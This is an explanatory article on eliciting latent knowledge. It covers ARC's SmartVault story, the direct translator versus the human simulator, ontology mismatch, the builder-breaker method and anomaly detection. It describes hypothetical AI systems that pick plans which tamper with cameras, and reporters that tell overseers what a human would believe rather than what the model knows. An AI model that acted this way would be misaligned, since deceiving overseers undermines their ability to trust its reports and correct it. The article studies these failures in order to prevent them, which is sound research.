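# Narrow and ambitious elicitation of a model's latent knowledge

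## Why a model may know more than it tells

Eliciting latent knowledge is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Latent knowledge here means whatever a trained model uses to make its predictions or choices but does not state in its outputs, and eliciting it means getting the model to report it honestly when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its name and usual form. It describes a security system whose best-looking plans might include tampering with its own cameras.

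Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. Ambitious elicitation also covers disputable cases, unfamiliar concepts and value judgements. ARC thinks narrow elicitation may well be enough for safety, and that researchers should start there in any case. ARC uses a story about a diamond to explain the situation from which both versions begin.

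### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators, and the actuators combine in so many ways that the owner doesn't know how to operate them, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a model called the predictor, which takes in the camera feed so far and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.

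People watch some of these forecast videos and say which ones look good, and another model learns to predict their verdicts. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences, finds one whose forecast video is predicted to look good to people, and carries it out. People judge only the outcome shown in the video, so they don't have to follow the actions, which may be far too complicated for them to understand.

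A video of a safe diamond can come from a safe diamond, from a replica on the pedestal, or from a camera that no longer shows the room. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling of the story, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The search ranks plans by their predicted videos, so it will pick a plan that lets him do this over one that stops him if the predicted video looks better. No part of the system needs to be malicious for this to happen.

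More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. Extra sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and an owner who must keep adding them to protect the diamond from the vault's own controller is already in a bad position. The owner could also refuse to use any system that picks incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. But if such systems turn out to work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one.

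### What the predictor has to know

ARC's alternative is to ask the model, which only makes sense if the model already has the answer. The rough argument that it does starts with a plan that feeds old footage into the camera from ten past two onwards. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts the frames that follow, which no longer depend on what happens in the room. To predict those frames, and also the black screen when someone botches the trick, the predictor must somehow process a hacked camera differently from a working one.

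Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define "knowing", but they give informal criteria for it. The two most important are that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and that the model predicts better because of that feature.

These criteria are harder to meet for a perfect fake than for a crude one. If every successful swap produced the same footage as an uneventful night, a predictor could forecast "diamond on pedestal" each time without distinguishing the two. It needs to distinguish them only if the difference sometimes shows up on film, for example because a replica slips or a screen in front of the lens tears an hour later. This seems likely for a predictor trained on a wide range of plans, but it is an assumption about the training data that accuracy on the perfect fakes alone would not establish.

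There is some mathematical support from a neighbouring setting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue goals made up of several steps, in an environment that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Take an agent whose chance of success, on every goal of up to $n$ steps, is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. They proved that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

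$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses either-or goals. The option the agent chooses shows which is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices give a close estimate of a transition's probability. For a transition that happens half the time, the choices of an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle goals of 51 steps give an estimate within about 0.11 of the true probability. So an agent with this general kind of competence must have a model of its environment, whatever its architecture.

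It is less clear how far this applies to the SmartVault. The theorem concerns agents that see the whole state of their environment and act without randomness, while the predictor sees a camera feed and has no goals. *General agents contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial views and to randomised agents, with a worse estimate for the randomised ones. A bigger gap is that an imperfect agent needs no model of very improbable transitions, as Richens and colleagues point out, and an ingenious theft is presumably one of those. Language models, at least, do sometimes compute information that their answers leave out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model said yes to every item, and so scored exactly 50%, but its internal scores for yes and no ranked the items well.

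### The reporter and the two things it could learn

ARC gives the predictor a second output, called the reporter. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

Training the reporter requires scenes labeled with correct answers, which people can supply only where they understand what happened. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest collecting the data while a weak AI runs the vault, since its plans are simple and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly on easy scenes will go on to answer honestly on hard ones. This is a reasonable hope because the predictor already represents what is going on, and putting that into words may well be the most natural way to answer.

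Unfortunately, at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well on the easy scenes. A direct translator answers from what the predictor has inferred about the world, while a human simulator gives the answers a person would give after seeing only the sensor data and the actions.

ARC explains the difference using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a variable, arrows show which variables depend on which, and each node has a probability for every value it can take, given the nodes that feed into it. Suppose the predictor uses one net and the person asking questions uses another. The predictor fixes the nodes for the video so far and the actions, then infers the rest, which might include the voltage on some wire, the location of the diamond and the video to come. A direct translator computes the nodes of the person's net as a function $T(z)$, where $z$ is everything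 the predictor has inferred. A human simulator takes only the video $v$ and the actions $a$ from the predictor and redoes the person's reasoning from those, computing $H(v, a)$. Training cannot distinguish the two as long as $T(z) = H(v, a)$ on every scene that people have labelled.

Here are four nights at the vault, with each reporter's answer to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Night | What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
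|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Nobody comes | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | A thief carries off the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Failed theft | A trap catches the thief | A struggle, then the diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect fake | A thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

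A labeller can reliably label every night except those with a perfect fake, and on the nights she can label, the honest reporter and the simulator both answer correctly. The owner built the reporter to handle perfect fakes, but no careful labeller would include them in the training data. A careless one would make matters worse by watching the tape, writing "yes", and so marking the honest answer as an error. (The table expands a comparison of two worlds in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.) If training produces the simulator, the owner has the original problem again, because the search will favour any tampering that people cannot detect.

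Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this reasoning as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. Elicitation aims only for honest answers, which can be false if that model is mistaken. They show that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every agent that gets the best possible feedback from the evaluator simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

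The second result applies only to training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents, in effect those that go by behaviour alone. It does not quantify the risk. It also does not rule out that strategies that look at the model's internals could work, or that ordinary training happens to favour translators.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the distinction outside the diamond story, to motivate a method for language models. The method trains a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

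### Ontology mismatch

A direct translator needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's variables and people's concepts. In ARC's example, a person thinks of the diamond's location as one of a few possibilities, such as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor may instead have one variable for each position $(x, y, z)$, whose value is whatever occupies that position. ARC calls this ontology mismatch, meaning that the model represents the world in parts that do not correspond to human concepts.

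This particular mismatch needs only a simple translation, because each human concept here is a large region of the predictor's space. The reporter searches the positions for the diamond and checks which of the person's answers covers that spot. If the spot is very far away, the answer is "out of the country".

Other mismatches could be much worse. A model might track atoms or fields where people think of solid objects. It might predict society from principles about how ideas spread, with no reference to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy case, in which the model's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and people would not recognise them as concepts. The dictionary could then become enormous while the effort of simulating a person stays the same, which is one reason preferring the simpler reporter may backfire.

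In *ARC's first technical report*, ARC called learning this mapping the core difficulty, and in *Prizes for ELK proposals* it conceded that it did not know how to do direct translation. The best reason Christiano and colleagues give for why a mapping should exist, which they present as an intuition, is that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality, so one could go from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the person's net. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues don't help here, because they assume that the model and its developers share the same variables. Friedl and colleagues leave open what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's picture of the world.

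### Builder and breaker

ARC works on this problem with pen and paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, meaning some combination of data, loss function (the score that training reduces) and penalties that should produce an honest reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says what reporter training ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's world makes no sense, but if the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

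The diamond story was one round of this game. The builder proposed training on easy scenes, hoping to get the direct translator. The breaker described a world where the predictor and the person use different Bayes nets, and where this training could produce the human simulator instead.

A breaker's case needs only to be possible, but the model in it must understand the question and give an unambiguously wrong answer despite knowing better. Christiano had set out the same approach earlier in *My research methodology*, where he alternates between thinking up an alignment algorithm and telling a plausible story about how it goes badly wrong. In one of those stories, an AI hacks cameras to show people a pleasant fiction. He insists on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems may break soon after systems overtake people, with little warning and not much time to find another.

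Christiano and colleagues agree that real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets, but argue that a method which fails on simple reasoning probably won't succeed on messy reasoning that contains the simple kind. That seems a good reason to distrust a strategy, but it doesn't show how often the strategy would fail on actual models, and one that fails on paper might work perfectly well in practice. Every strategy in ARC's 2021 report either failed on paper or was left in doubt. Christiano nonetheless put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In early 2022 ARC invited proposals from outsiders, received 197 and awarded $274,000, though most explored ideas that it had already considered.

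The rules of the game depend on which failures count. ARC counts it as a failure if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the reporter's output indicates that all is well. It sets aside the case of a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because people could argue indefinitely about whether that is a robbery. A predictor good enough to run the vault might hold a great deal of information about both cases, and about much else its owner has never thought to ask about. People still have to settle how much of this information they must be able to draw out before they can safely let such a system act, and whether the unambiguous facts are enough.

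## What the narrow version asks, and where it stops

A question is narrow if its answer would be clear to someone who knew what had happened. The person asking may be unable to judge the answer, and in the cases that matter she usually is. For example, "Is the diamond in the vault?" is still a narrow question when a perfect fake would lead everyone watching the video to answer it wrongly.

Christiano and colleagues leave out questions whose answers depend on how one defines a word, and they don't require the model to teach people concepts they lack. They also accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about. These limits apply to the kind of question, not to the number of questions or the model's ability. A single reporter might have to answer thousands of clear questions about a vault run by a superhuman AI.

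ARC's example also avoids questions about the AI's own mind. Whether a camera shows the real room is a fact about the outside world, and the owner can act on the answer without deciding whether the AI is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do. If the reporter answers that the video doesn't show the real room, she can reject the plan without learning how the tampering would work.

### The success condition

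ARC states the problem relative to an ordinary model, not modified for honesty, which it calls the unaligned benchmark. To train it, someone chooses a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ and an architecture $M_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, then uses an optimisation algorithm to find parameters $\theta^*$ that make the loss small. The model might forecast video, predict the labels people give to images, or choose actions to earn a reward.

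To solve the problem, a builder has to supply a modified architecture $M^+_\theta$ that does the same job and can then answer a question $Q$ in plain language. The builder also has to supply a way to train it. There are four requirements:

- Training takes about as much computation as the benchmark needs.
- The trained model runs about as fast as $M_{\theta^*}$.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is close to $\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta^*})$.
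- When someone asks $Q$, it gives an answer $A$ that it does not unambiguously know to be worse than some other answer $A'$.

ARC set the requirements on cost and performance to remove the economic incentive to use the risky model. These requirements rule out some otherwise attractive solutions, such as having AI assistants teach people everything the predictor knows about the world so that no plan could fool them. Training assistants that can explain all this could take far more computation than training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

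The last requirement, honesty, depends on what the model knows, so a false answer can still meet it. Suppose a person operates the vault by hand and invents a trick that deceives both the camera and the predictor. The reporter will answer that the diamond is safe, which is false, but the model has no better answer to give. But a reporter that always answered "I don't know" would presumably fail, because on many nights the model would know that "no" was a better answer.

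In an appendix on errors in the training data, Christiano and colleagues propose a loss for the reporter along the same lines. For each answer $A$, some procedure generates an alternative $A'$. The loss is 1 if a person is confident that $A$ is worse than $A'$, and 0 otherwise. This is much more forgiving than training the reporter to reproduce people's answers exactly. Exact copying would give the human simulator an advantage wherever people's answers have an arbitrary quirk, since it can reproduce the quirk and an honest reporter has no reason to.

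This loss is difficult to apply to probabilities because people can seldom call one clearly wrong. If the diamond stays in the room and the reporter had given that a 10% chance, it isn't obvious that 90% would have been a better answer, since unlikely things do happen. ARC's solution has the reporter answer about one definite scenario at a time. The predictor samples a scenario $z$ according to the probabilities it assigns, and the reporter answers only about that scenario. If the predictor assigns a 90% chance to the diamond being gone, about 900 of every 1,000 sampled scenarios will have no diamond in the room, and the reporter should answer "no" in those. A "yes" in any of them is clearly wrong, and the proportion of "no" answers recovers the 90% probability.

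Even with this repair, the loss doesn't rule out the human simulator, because it penalises only answers that a person knows to be worse, while the success condition concerns answers that the model knows to be worse.

### When a model counts as knowing better

In the game between builder and breaker, a bad answer defeats a training strategy only if three conditions hold. First, the model understands the question, which it does if it could predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Second, the answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete and the situation is a central example of, say, tampering. Third, the model knows that the answer is wrong, which is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but its reporter denies that the event happened.

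The case of a convincing replica meets all three conditions. If the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera because the plan puts a replica there, it very probably represents the real diamond as gone. If it can also predict what people say about "diamond" and "still in the room", it has the information needed to answer the owner's question.

ARC relies mostly on judgement to decide whether a model knew something, but Christiano and colleagues do give seven informal criteria, including the two most important ones from the previous section. Consider a thief who puts a screen in front of the lens that shows an undisturbed room, and carries off the diamond behind it. An hour later the screen tears, and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The predictor forecasts all of this footage correctly. The owner asks whether the diamond is still in the room after the theft, and the reporter answers "yes"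 ($A$) when it should answer "no" ($A'$). The criteria apply as follows:

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, which ARC calls $Z$. Here $Z$ is the location of the diamond, and the question has the same plain meaning on this night as in all the relevant training scenes.
2. $A$ and $A'$ are very different answers. "Yes" and "no" are as different as they could be. If the question were about a quantity, the two estimates would have to be far apart compared with the uncertainty about it.
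3. $Z$ has visible effects that people roughly understand. An absent diamond leaves an empty pedestal, which anyone can see once the screen tears.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases. It would also answer correctly where people could work out $Z$ for themselves, if this lowered its loss.
5. $Z$ matters to the task the model was trained on. The best forecast of the footage depends on where the diamond is.
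6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks $Z$, and the model has a lower loss because of it.
7. The same feature helps on this particular night. The forecast of an empty pedestal scores well because the diamond is gone, and it would have scored badly if the diamond had still been there.

The seventh criterion is the hardest to apply because ARC refers only to "some kind of counterfactual" without specifying which one. If the screen never tears, a forecast of a safe diamond scores equally well whether or not the diamond is there. The criterion therefore isn't met if the comparison is with a quiet night, but it probably is if the comparison is with a night on which the thief fumbles, runs away and leaves the diamond behind, because that footage would look very different.

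This matters less than it might seem, because the criteria aren't a definition of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues treat a case that clearly meets all seven as compelling evidence against a training strategy, but they don't claim that a model must meet all seven to know something. They also allow that a model could meet all seven and intuitively still not know, in which case the builder would have to argue that it doesn't. They don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem, and they leave the final decision to human judgement.

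ARC admits that its vagueness about what counts as knowledge is unsatisfying. Friedl and colleagues define honesty exactly, but only by assuming that the model and its developers share the same variables. ARC argues that the vagueness hasn't yet affected any verdict, since every strategy it has examined fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knew. This is a good defence when rejecting strategies, but it would be weaker when approving one, because approval would also depend on the disputed cases.

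### The normal causal history

A predictor could know an enormous number of unambiguous facts, most of which wouldn't matter to the owner. To defeat a strategy, the breaker has to show that the model hid something that matters. ARC's informal test for this is whether what people see came from the ordinary chain of events they have in mind.

Suppose an AI system has been looking after some people, and the forecast video shows them safe and well. A viewer assumes that the AI met their needs, that they went on living normal lives, and that working cameras recorded this. That is the normal causal history of the video. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same pictures:

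- The data don't come from the camera.
- The camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera works but points at a moving picture of a person.
- It films automata that look like people.
- It films real people who have learned to act happy.
- It films the original people, but tiny computers now control some of their neurons.

In each of these cases, someone had to do extra work to make things look normal. A moving picture in front of the lens could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their day only because somebody took great care to make it do so. The viewer sees the same images as before, but the explanation for them is completely different.

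So people must be able to tell the normal history from all the others, but they don't need to find out which of the others took place. If someone has kidnapped a woman and put a double in her place, the reporter must not let people believe that the woman they see looks the same as yesterday because she is the same person. It doesn't have to describe the kidnapping, which might involve technology that nobody has heard of. ARC would even accept the answer that the resemblance "just happened by chance".

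In this case, even this seemingly very weak standard leads to an alarming answer. Nobody thinks that a stranger would look exactly like the missing woman by chance, so anyone who hears that answer will know that the ordinary explanation is false. "By chance" here covers everything that people don't model and treat as noise. Christiano and colleagues add that, for people with a richer picture of the world, it might be better for the AI to answer that something beyond its understanding has happened, though they don't think the difference matters much.

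The Alignment Research Center's later post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a possible method. The first step is to take scenes without tampering and find the normal reason $\pi$ why the predicted video looks as if the diamond stayed in the vault. The second is to test, on each new scene, whether $\pi$ still applies or something different is happening, without having to understand what that is.

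ARC's 2021 report gives an example of what a reason might be. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. Suppose the predictor has one neuron for "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another for "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a strong connection from the first to the second. That connection would explain the regularity without anyone running the whole model on many inputs. If somebody looped old footage, the video would still show a diamond at 11 minutes, but the connection would no longer be the reason. Real networks are unlikely to be this tidy, and ARC describes the outline as a vague hope that hides much of the complexity.

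People also have to decide which links in the chain should be normal. Suppose an AI system cures a patient with a treatment that no doctor understands. Her family want her to look well on camera for the normal reason, that she is well and the camera works. But they accept an unusual reason for her being well, because without the treatment she would still be ill. A detector that flagged every unusual link would flag everything useful that a very capable system did. ARC has described a possible strategy for handling this, though Christiano is less confident that it will work than he is in the choice of research focus. The informal test only works where people can say which links they are relying on.

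### Bob's two answers

ARC works through several borderline cases to clarify the test, but it doesn't think research should focus on them, because a strategy with no unambiguous failures would already be a great advance.

Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he picks 7 because tiny machines in his brain changed the electric field around a neuron. If Alice asks why he said 7, the reporter may answer that it was random. She never had a more detailed explanation in mind, and she already treats the chemistry of Bob's neurons as noise. Christiano and colleagues treat the chemistry of the tiny machines as noise too.

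Alice then asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". This time someone has replaced the part of his brain that would normally recall the answer with a machine that works it out and makes his neurons produce the word. It would be unambiguously wrong to say that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school. Alice does have an explanation in mind, that he knows the capital and is inclined to tell the truth, and it corresponds to something real in a normal brain even though she couldn't describe how memory works.

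The narrow version therefore requires a model to report machines in someone's brain only if they have made people's explanation of that person's behaviour false. ARC doesn't require a warning about machines that could influence someone's neurons but aren't doing much at the moment, since the ordinary explanations of that person's behaviour still hold.

People who understand more can therefore get more out of the same reporter. A neurologist who knew what normally makes someone pick a 7 would have an explanation that the machines could make false, and then "it was random" might no longer be an adequate answer. Somebody could also steer Bob's apparently random choices for years without the reporter ever having to mention it. ARC accepts this gap and proposes to deal with such influence by other means.

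### The chair and the ship

An AI might describe the world as fields in constant flux, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects that stay the same. Suppose one of them asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nothing unusual has happened, the AI should answer "yes". It may not represent the chair as one lasting object, but she uses that idea to explain why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05.

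Suppose someone secretly took the chair away at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. The new chair looks the same because someone chose it carefully, so the reporter must not answer that it's the original chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This requirement holds even if the swap relied on principles that people don't understand.

Someone could also replace the whole chair between 7:05 and 7:06, one tiny piece at a time. People could reasonably disagree about whether the result is the same chair, and the reporter doesn't have to settle that. But answering that nothing has happened to the chair would still be unambiguously wrong.

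The ship of Theseus is a puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one until no original plank is left. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the possible reasons why the ship still looks the same, but it doesn't have to decide whether it is the same ship. Here, the ship looks the same because people tend to choose new parts that resemble the old ones. The case would be very different if it looked the same by chance or for reasons that people couldn't understand.

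The same reasoning seems to apply to the thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time. ARC sets aside the question of whether that is a robbery. But if the owner asks whether the diamond looks the same because it has been sitting there untouched, the answer is clearly no. She can get a clear answer about a borderline event by asking how things came to look this way, without using the disputed word "robbery".

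### Miasma

The miasma case is harder because the people asking wrongly believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, while the AI knows that viruses do. Christiano and colleagues would never accept such a case as a compelling counterexample, because the people's idea of miasma isn't rich enough to make most statements about it clearly true or false. The researchers regard the right answer as more a problem for philosophy than for machine learning. The narrow version doesn't require the AI to teach anyone about viruses or to explain what it believes about miasma.

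They do have an intuition about what the AI should answer. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only shared cause the AI's overseers can think of, the AI should answer that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. But if a poisoner got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, the AI should answer that it wasn't miasma, because the poisoner only reproduced the same pattern by coincidence.

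So ARC takes a word to refer to whatever normally produces the evidence that people associate with it, even if they are wrong about what that thing is. This naturally extends the chair case, where "the same chair" has to refer to something in a world of fields. It's less comfortable here because an AI that answers "yes, there was miasma" lets people go on believing in bad air, which some people would call dishonest. Whether the answer meets the success condition depends on whether the AI unambiguously knows a better one, and that's hard to say for a concept this confused.

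### A strawberry from scratch

Suppose people ask an AI system to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. The reporter doesn't have to answer correctly whether the result is really a strawberry, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. That also makes it unclear whether the camera shows a strawberry because there is one on the plate.

Christiano and colleagues think people can get unambiguous answers about a strawberry by asking about its history. An ordinary strawberry came from a strawberry plant. If a machine assembled this one by means completely alien to people, the best explanation it could give them might be that the atoms came together at random, or that something beyond their understanding happened. They could conclude from either answer that the strawberry didn't grow in the normal way.

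A determined AI could make a plant from scratch and pick the strawberry from it. People would then ask where the plant came from. A normal plant grew from a seed, and the seed came from another plant. If they keep asking, they eventually reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, and there is no doubt about that plant.

This approach doesn't require a classifier that tells which patterns of atoms are strawberries, unlike the proposals ARC contrasts it with. But it only identifies things with an ordinary past. If a machine makes a perfect strawberry and a poisonous imitation, both have an abnormal history, so asking about their history doesn't distinguish them. Someone who wants to eat the machine's strawberry will have to ask something else, such as whether it would make her ill, and that question may not be clear.

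### Clear questions about strange situations

It's easy to think that narrow elicitation covers only familiar situations. In fact it covers strange ones too, provided the question about them is clear. The question can be clear or unclear and the situation can be familiar or strange, in any combination:

| | Familiar situation | Strange situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear question** | A thief walks out with the diamond in his pocket. "Is the diamond in the vault?" | An AI removes the diamond and corrupts the camera's memory by using a fact about transistors that no person knows. "Is the diamond in the vault?" |
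| **Unclear question** | A crew replaces every plank of a ship over many years. "Is it still the same ship?" | A machine builds something like a strawberry from loose atoms. "Is it really a strawberry?" |

Narrow elicitation covers the two cases in the top row. The transistor attack comes from one of ARC's counterexamples to a strategy in which a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what happened. The attack relies on physics that none of these people know, so they could study the plan for as long as they liked and see nothing wrong with it. But they know what it means for a diamond to be in a vault, and anyone who knew where it had gone could say at once whether it was still there.

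The ship of Theseus shows that a familiar question can still be unclear. People can know when the crew replaced each plank and still disagree about whether it's the same ship. An honest AI couldn't settle the disagreement, because the people disagreeing aren't missing any facts.

In the forum discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar distinguished two problems. Observations may be misleading, as when a camera shows a diamond that isn't there, and the world may get into states that the person labelling the data can't judge. ARC began with the first problem, and narrow elicitation clearly has to deal with it. It's less clear what narrow elicitation has to do about the second.

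Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, who wrote ARC's 2021 report with Christiano, answered that the means may be incomprehensible and the world strange, as long as the question remains clear. In a footnote to the report, the three similarly say that people may be unable to follow the events that led up to a theft but can easily understand afterward that the diamond is not in the room.

This reply covers only some of the states that Kumar had in mind, those the labeller can't judge unaided only because she lacks information. If she were given every relevant fact in words she already understands, she would learn after the transistor attack that the diamond is in a van forty miles away, and she would immediately know how to answer. With the machine-made strawberry, she could learn where every atom came from and still not know whether to call it a strawberry, so the reply doesn't cover that case.

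Much of the theory therefore depends on describing the outcome in ordinary words, even when no one can understand how it came about. This is easy for a diamond, which is either in the vault or not, but harder for people, because a strange enough process might change a person so much that people would dispute whether they were "safe" or "the same person". Whether the line between clear and unclear questions holds in such cases is a separate problem.

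ARC chose the limits of the narrow version partly in response to earlier work on ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's model of the world with people's. Christiano and colleagues credit researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with an interest in this problem long before ARC's. The earlier discussions often focused on edge cases and aimed for a translation robust enough to evaluate complicated actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC considered calling its report "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, it decided that the focus was different enough to need a new name.

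A related problem is model splintering, in which someone has to carry a reward function over from one model of the world to another. The problem is usually stated with a partial translation between the two models already available. According to Christiano and colleagues, that partial translation would be enough for narrow elicitation. They call model splintering, in a sense, the other half of ontology identification, and they explicitly set it aside.

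## What the ambitious version would add, and why some want it

The mildest form of ambitious elicitation takes on the unclear cases that ARC sets aside, but some people want much more. The table lists five demands, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a question that narrow elicitation would leave unanswered.

| What the model must do | A question it would have to answer | What a narrow reporter would offer instead |
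|---|---|---|
| Settle borderline cases as people would after reflection | "Machines have taken over most of this man's brain, cell by cell. Is he still the same man?" | A warning that the usual explanations of his behaviour no longer hold |
| Explain concepts that people lack | "What made the guests ill?", from someone who has heard of miasma but not of viruses | Perhaps only that miasma was present |
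| Report whether something people would reject shaped a choice | "Did anything I would object to influence my vote?" | Whether anyone threatened her or altered her ballot |
| Judge how good an outcome is | "Does this alien form of life matter morally?" | Where the creatures live and what they look like |
| Report everything that any part of the model knows | "What else should I have asked about this plan?" | Answers to the clear questions she did ask |

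Borderline cases and missing concepts call for different kinds of help. With the man whose brain is mostly machines, as with the ship of Theseus, the best the model can do is predict what people would conclude after thinking about it for a long time. That is a prediction about the people, and it may differ from person to person. The question about the guests has a factual answer, which is part of the model's latent knowledge, but the person asking has no words for it, so the model would have to teach her about viruses.

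A model that did both might still fail to report a hidden influence on someone's vote. Reporting it would require knowing how the vote came about and which influences the voter would reject if she understood them, including any that nobody has a name for. Christiano and colleagues think the kinds of training strategy they explored probably couldn't achieve this.

Anyone choosing between plans would naturally ask, "How good are the consequences of this plan?" That question is far outside the scope of the narrow version. Judging a very distant future would require facts that narrow elicitation can't explain to people. Deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts that nobody has yet. It would also bring back all the weaker demands, because someone would have to work out what goes on inside the creatures, decide whether a word like "pain" applies to it, and make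 sure that nobody had steered them towards a convenient answer.

### Everything that any part of the model knows

The broadest demand is older than ARC's report. Christiano described it in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), while asking whether large teams of people with AI assistants could follow any reasoning that works. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any computation somewhat smaller than itself.

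The first is to decide what the question-answering system, $A$, believes. Here Christiano simply asks it and takes the answers at face value.

The second is to decide what another computation, $C$, believes, when $C$ may not answer questions at all. Christiano allows any reasonable way of reading beliefs into it. Given a chess program, one could assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth, or assume that it is trying to play like a person and infer what it believes about people. One could also take a single part of a program, such as a routine that arranges data in memory, and read into it beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. A reading is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard computation itself. Christiano calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

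The third step compares the two sets of beliefs. It would be natural to require $A$ to be more accurate than $C$ on every question, but nothing could meet that requirement, because even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. Someone who learns that the alarm went off will think a theft more likely, and she'll be further from the truth if a cat set it off. Christiano therefore compares them from the point of view of a judge. Write $E$ for the judge's expectations, $E_A$ for those of $A$ and $E_C$ for those read into $C$. Then $E_A$ dominates $E_C$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

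$$E[X \mid \Phi(E_A, E_C)] = E\big[\,E_A[X] \mid \Phi(E_A, E_C)\big]$$

If $A$ dominates $C$, the judge goes by $A$, whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs. Let $X$ be 1 if the diamond is in the vault at midnight and 0 if it isn't. Suppose she learns that $A$ puts the chance that $X = 1$ at about 10% and $C$ puts it at about 90%. Her own estimate must then be about 10%, because she thinks $A$ has already taken account of anything useful in $C$'s beliefs.

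No fixed system could dominate every computation, since some computation will always be more sophisticated. The definition therefore lets the system grow with the computation $C$ it is compared to. In the practical version, the system can use $C$ as a hint, for instance by sharing its weights and activations if $C$ is a neural network. Christiano writes this system as $A[C]$, and calls the family of systems universal if $A[C]$ dominates every reasonable reading of $C$, for every $C$.

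In an example from the discussion below the post, $C$ proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor that an attacker could use to take it over. If the backdoor would really work, $A[C]$ has to know about it, whichever part of $C$ came up with it and even if no person could have followed the reasoning.

Universality is a much harder test than the one ARC later used. ARC counts only undisputed failures, whereas a single reasonable reading on which $C$ is better informed rules out universality. But universality covers only what the computation has worked out. If no part of the model has worked out anything about whether the aliens matter, a universal system can leave the question open, so even the broadest requirement about knowledge doesn't guarantee a value judgement.

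The definition also depends on who is judging. Engineers at Google could reasonably expect their AI to serve its users well, while a user with different beliefs might not. Worse, $A$ has to know every fact that the judge knows. One commenter pointed out that this fails if the judge has just thought up a random number. Christiano regards the dependence on the judge as a flaw of this definition and hopes a better one would rest on justified belief, though he sees no obvious way to write it.

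### The case for asking more

One reason to want the ambitious version is that people may have to decide about things they can't yet describe. Christiano gave a short version of this argument in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), though there the two words describe kinds of value learning, the attempt to build an AI that finds out what a person wants and helps her get it. An ambitious value learner finds out what she wants in the very long run. If she died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow one learns, for example, that she is trying to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps with that.

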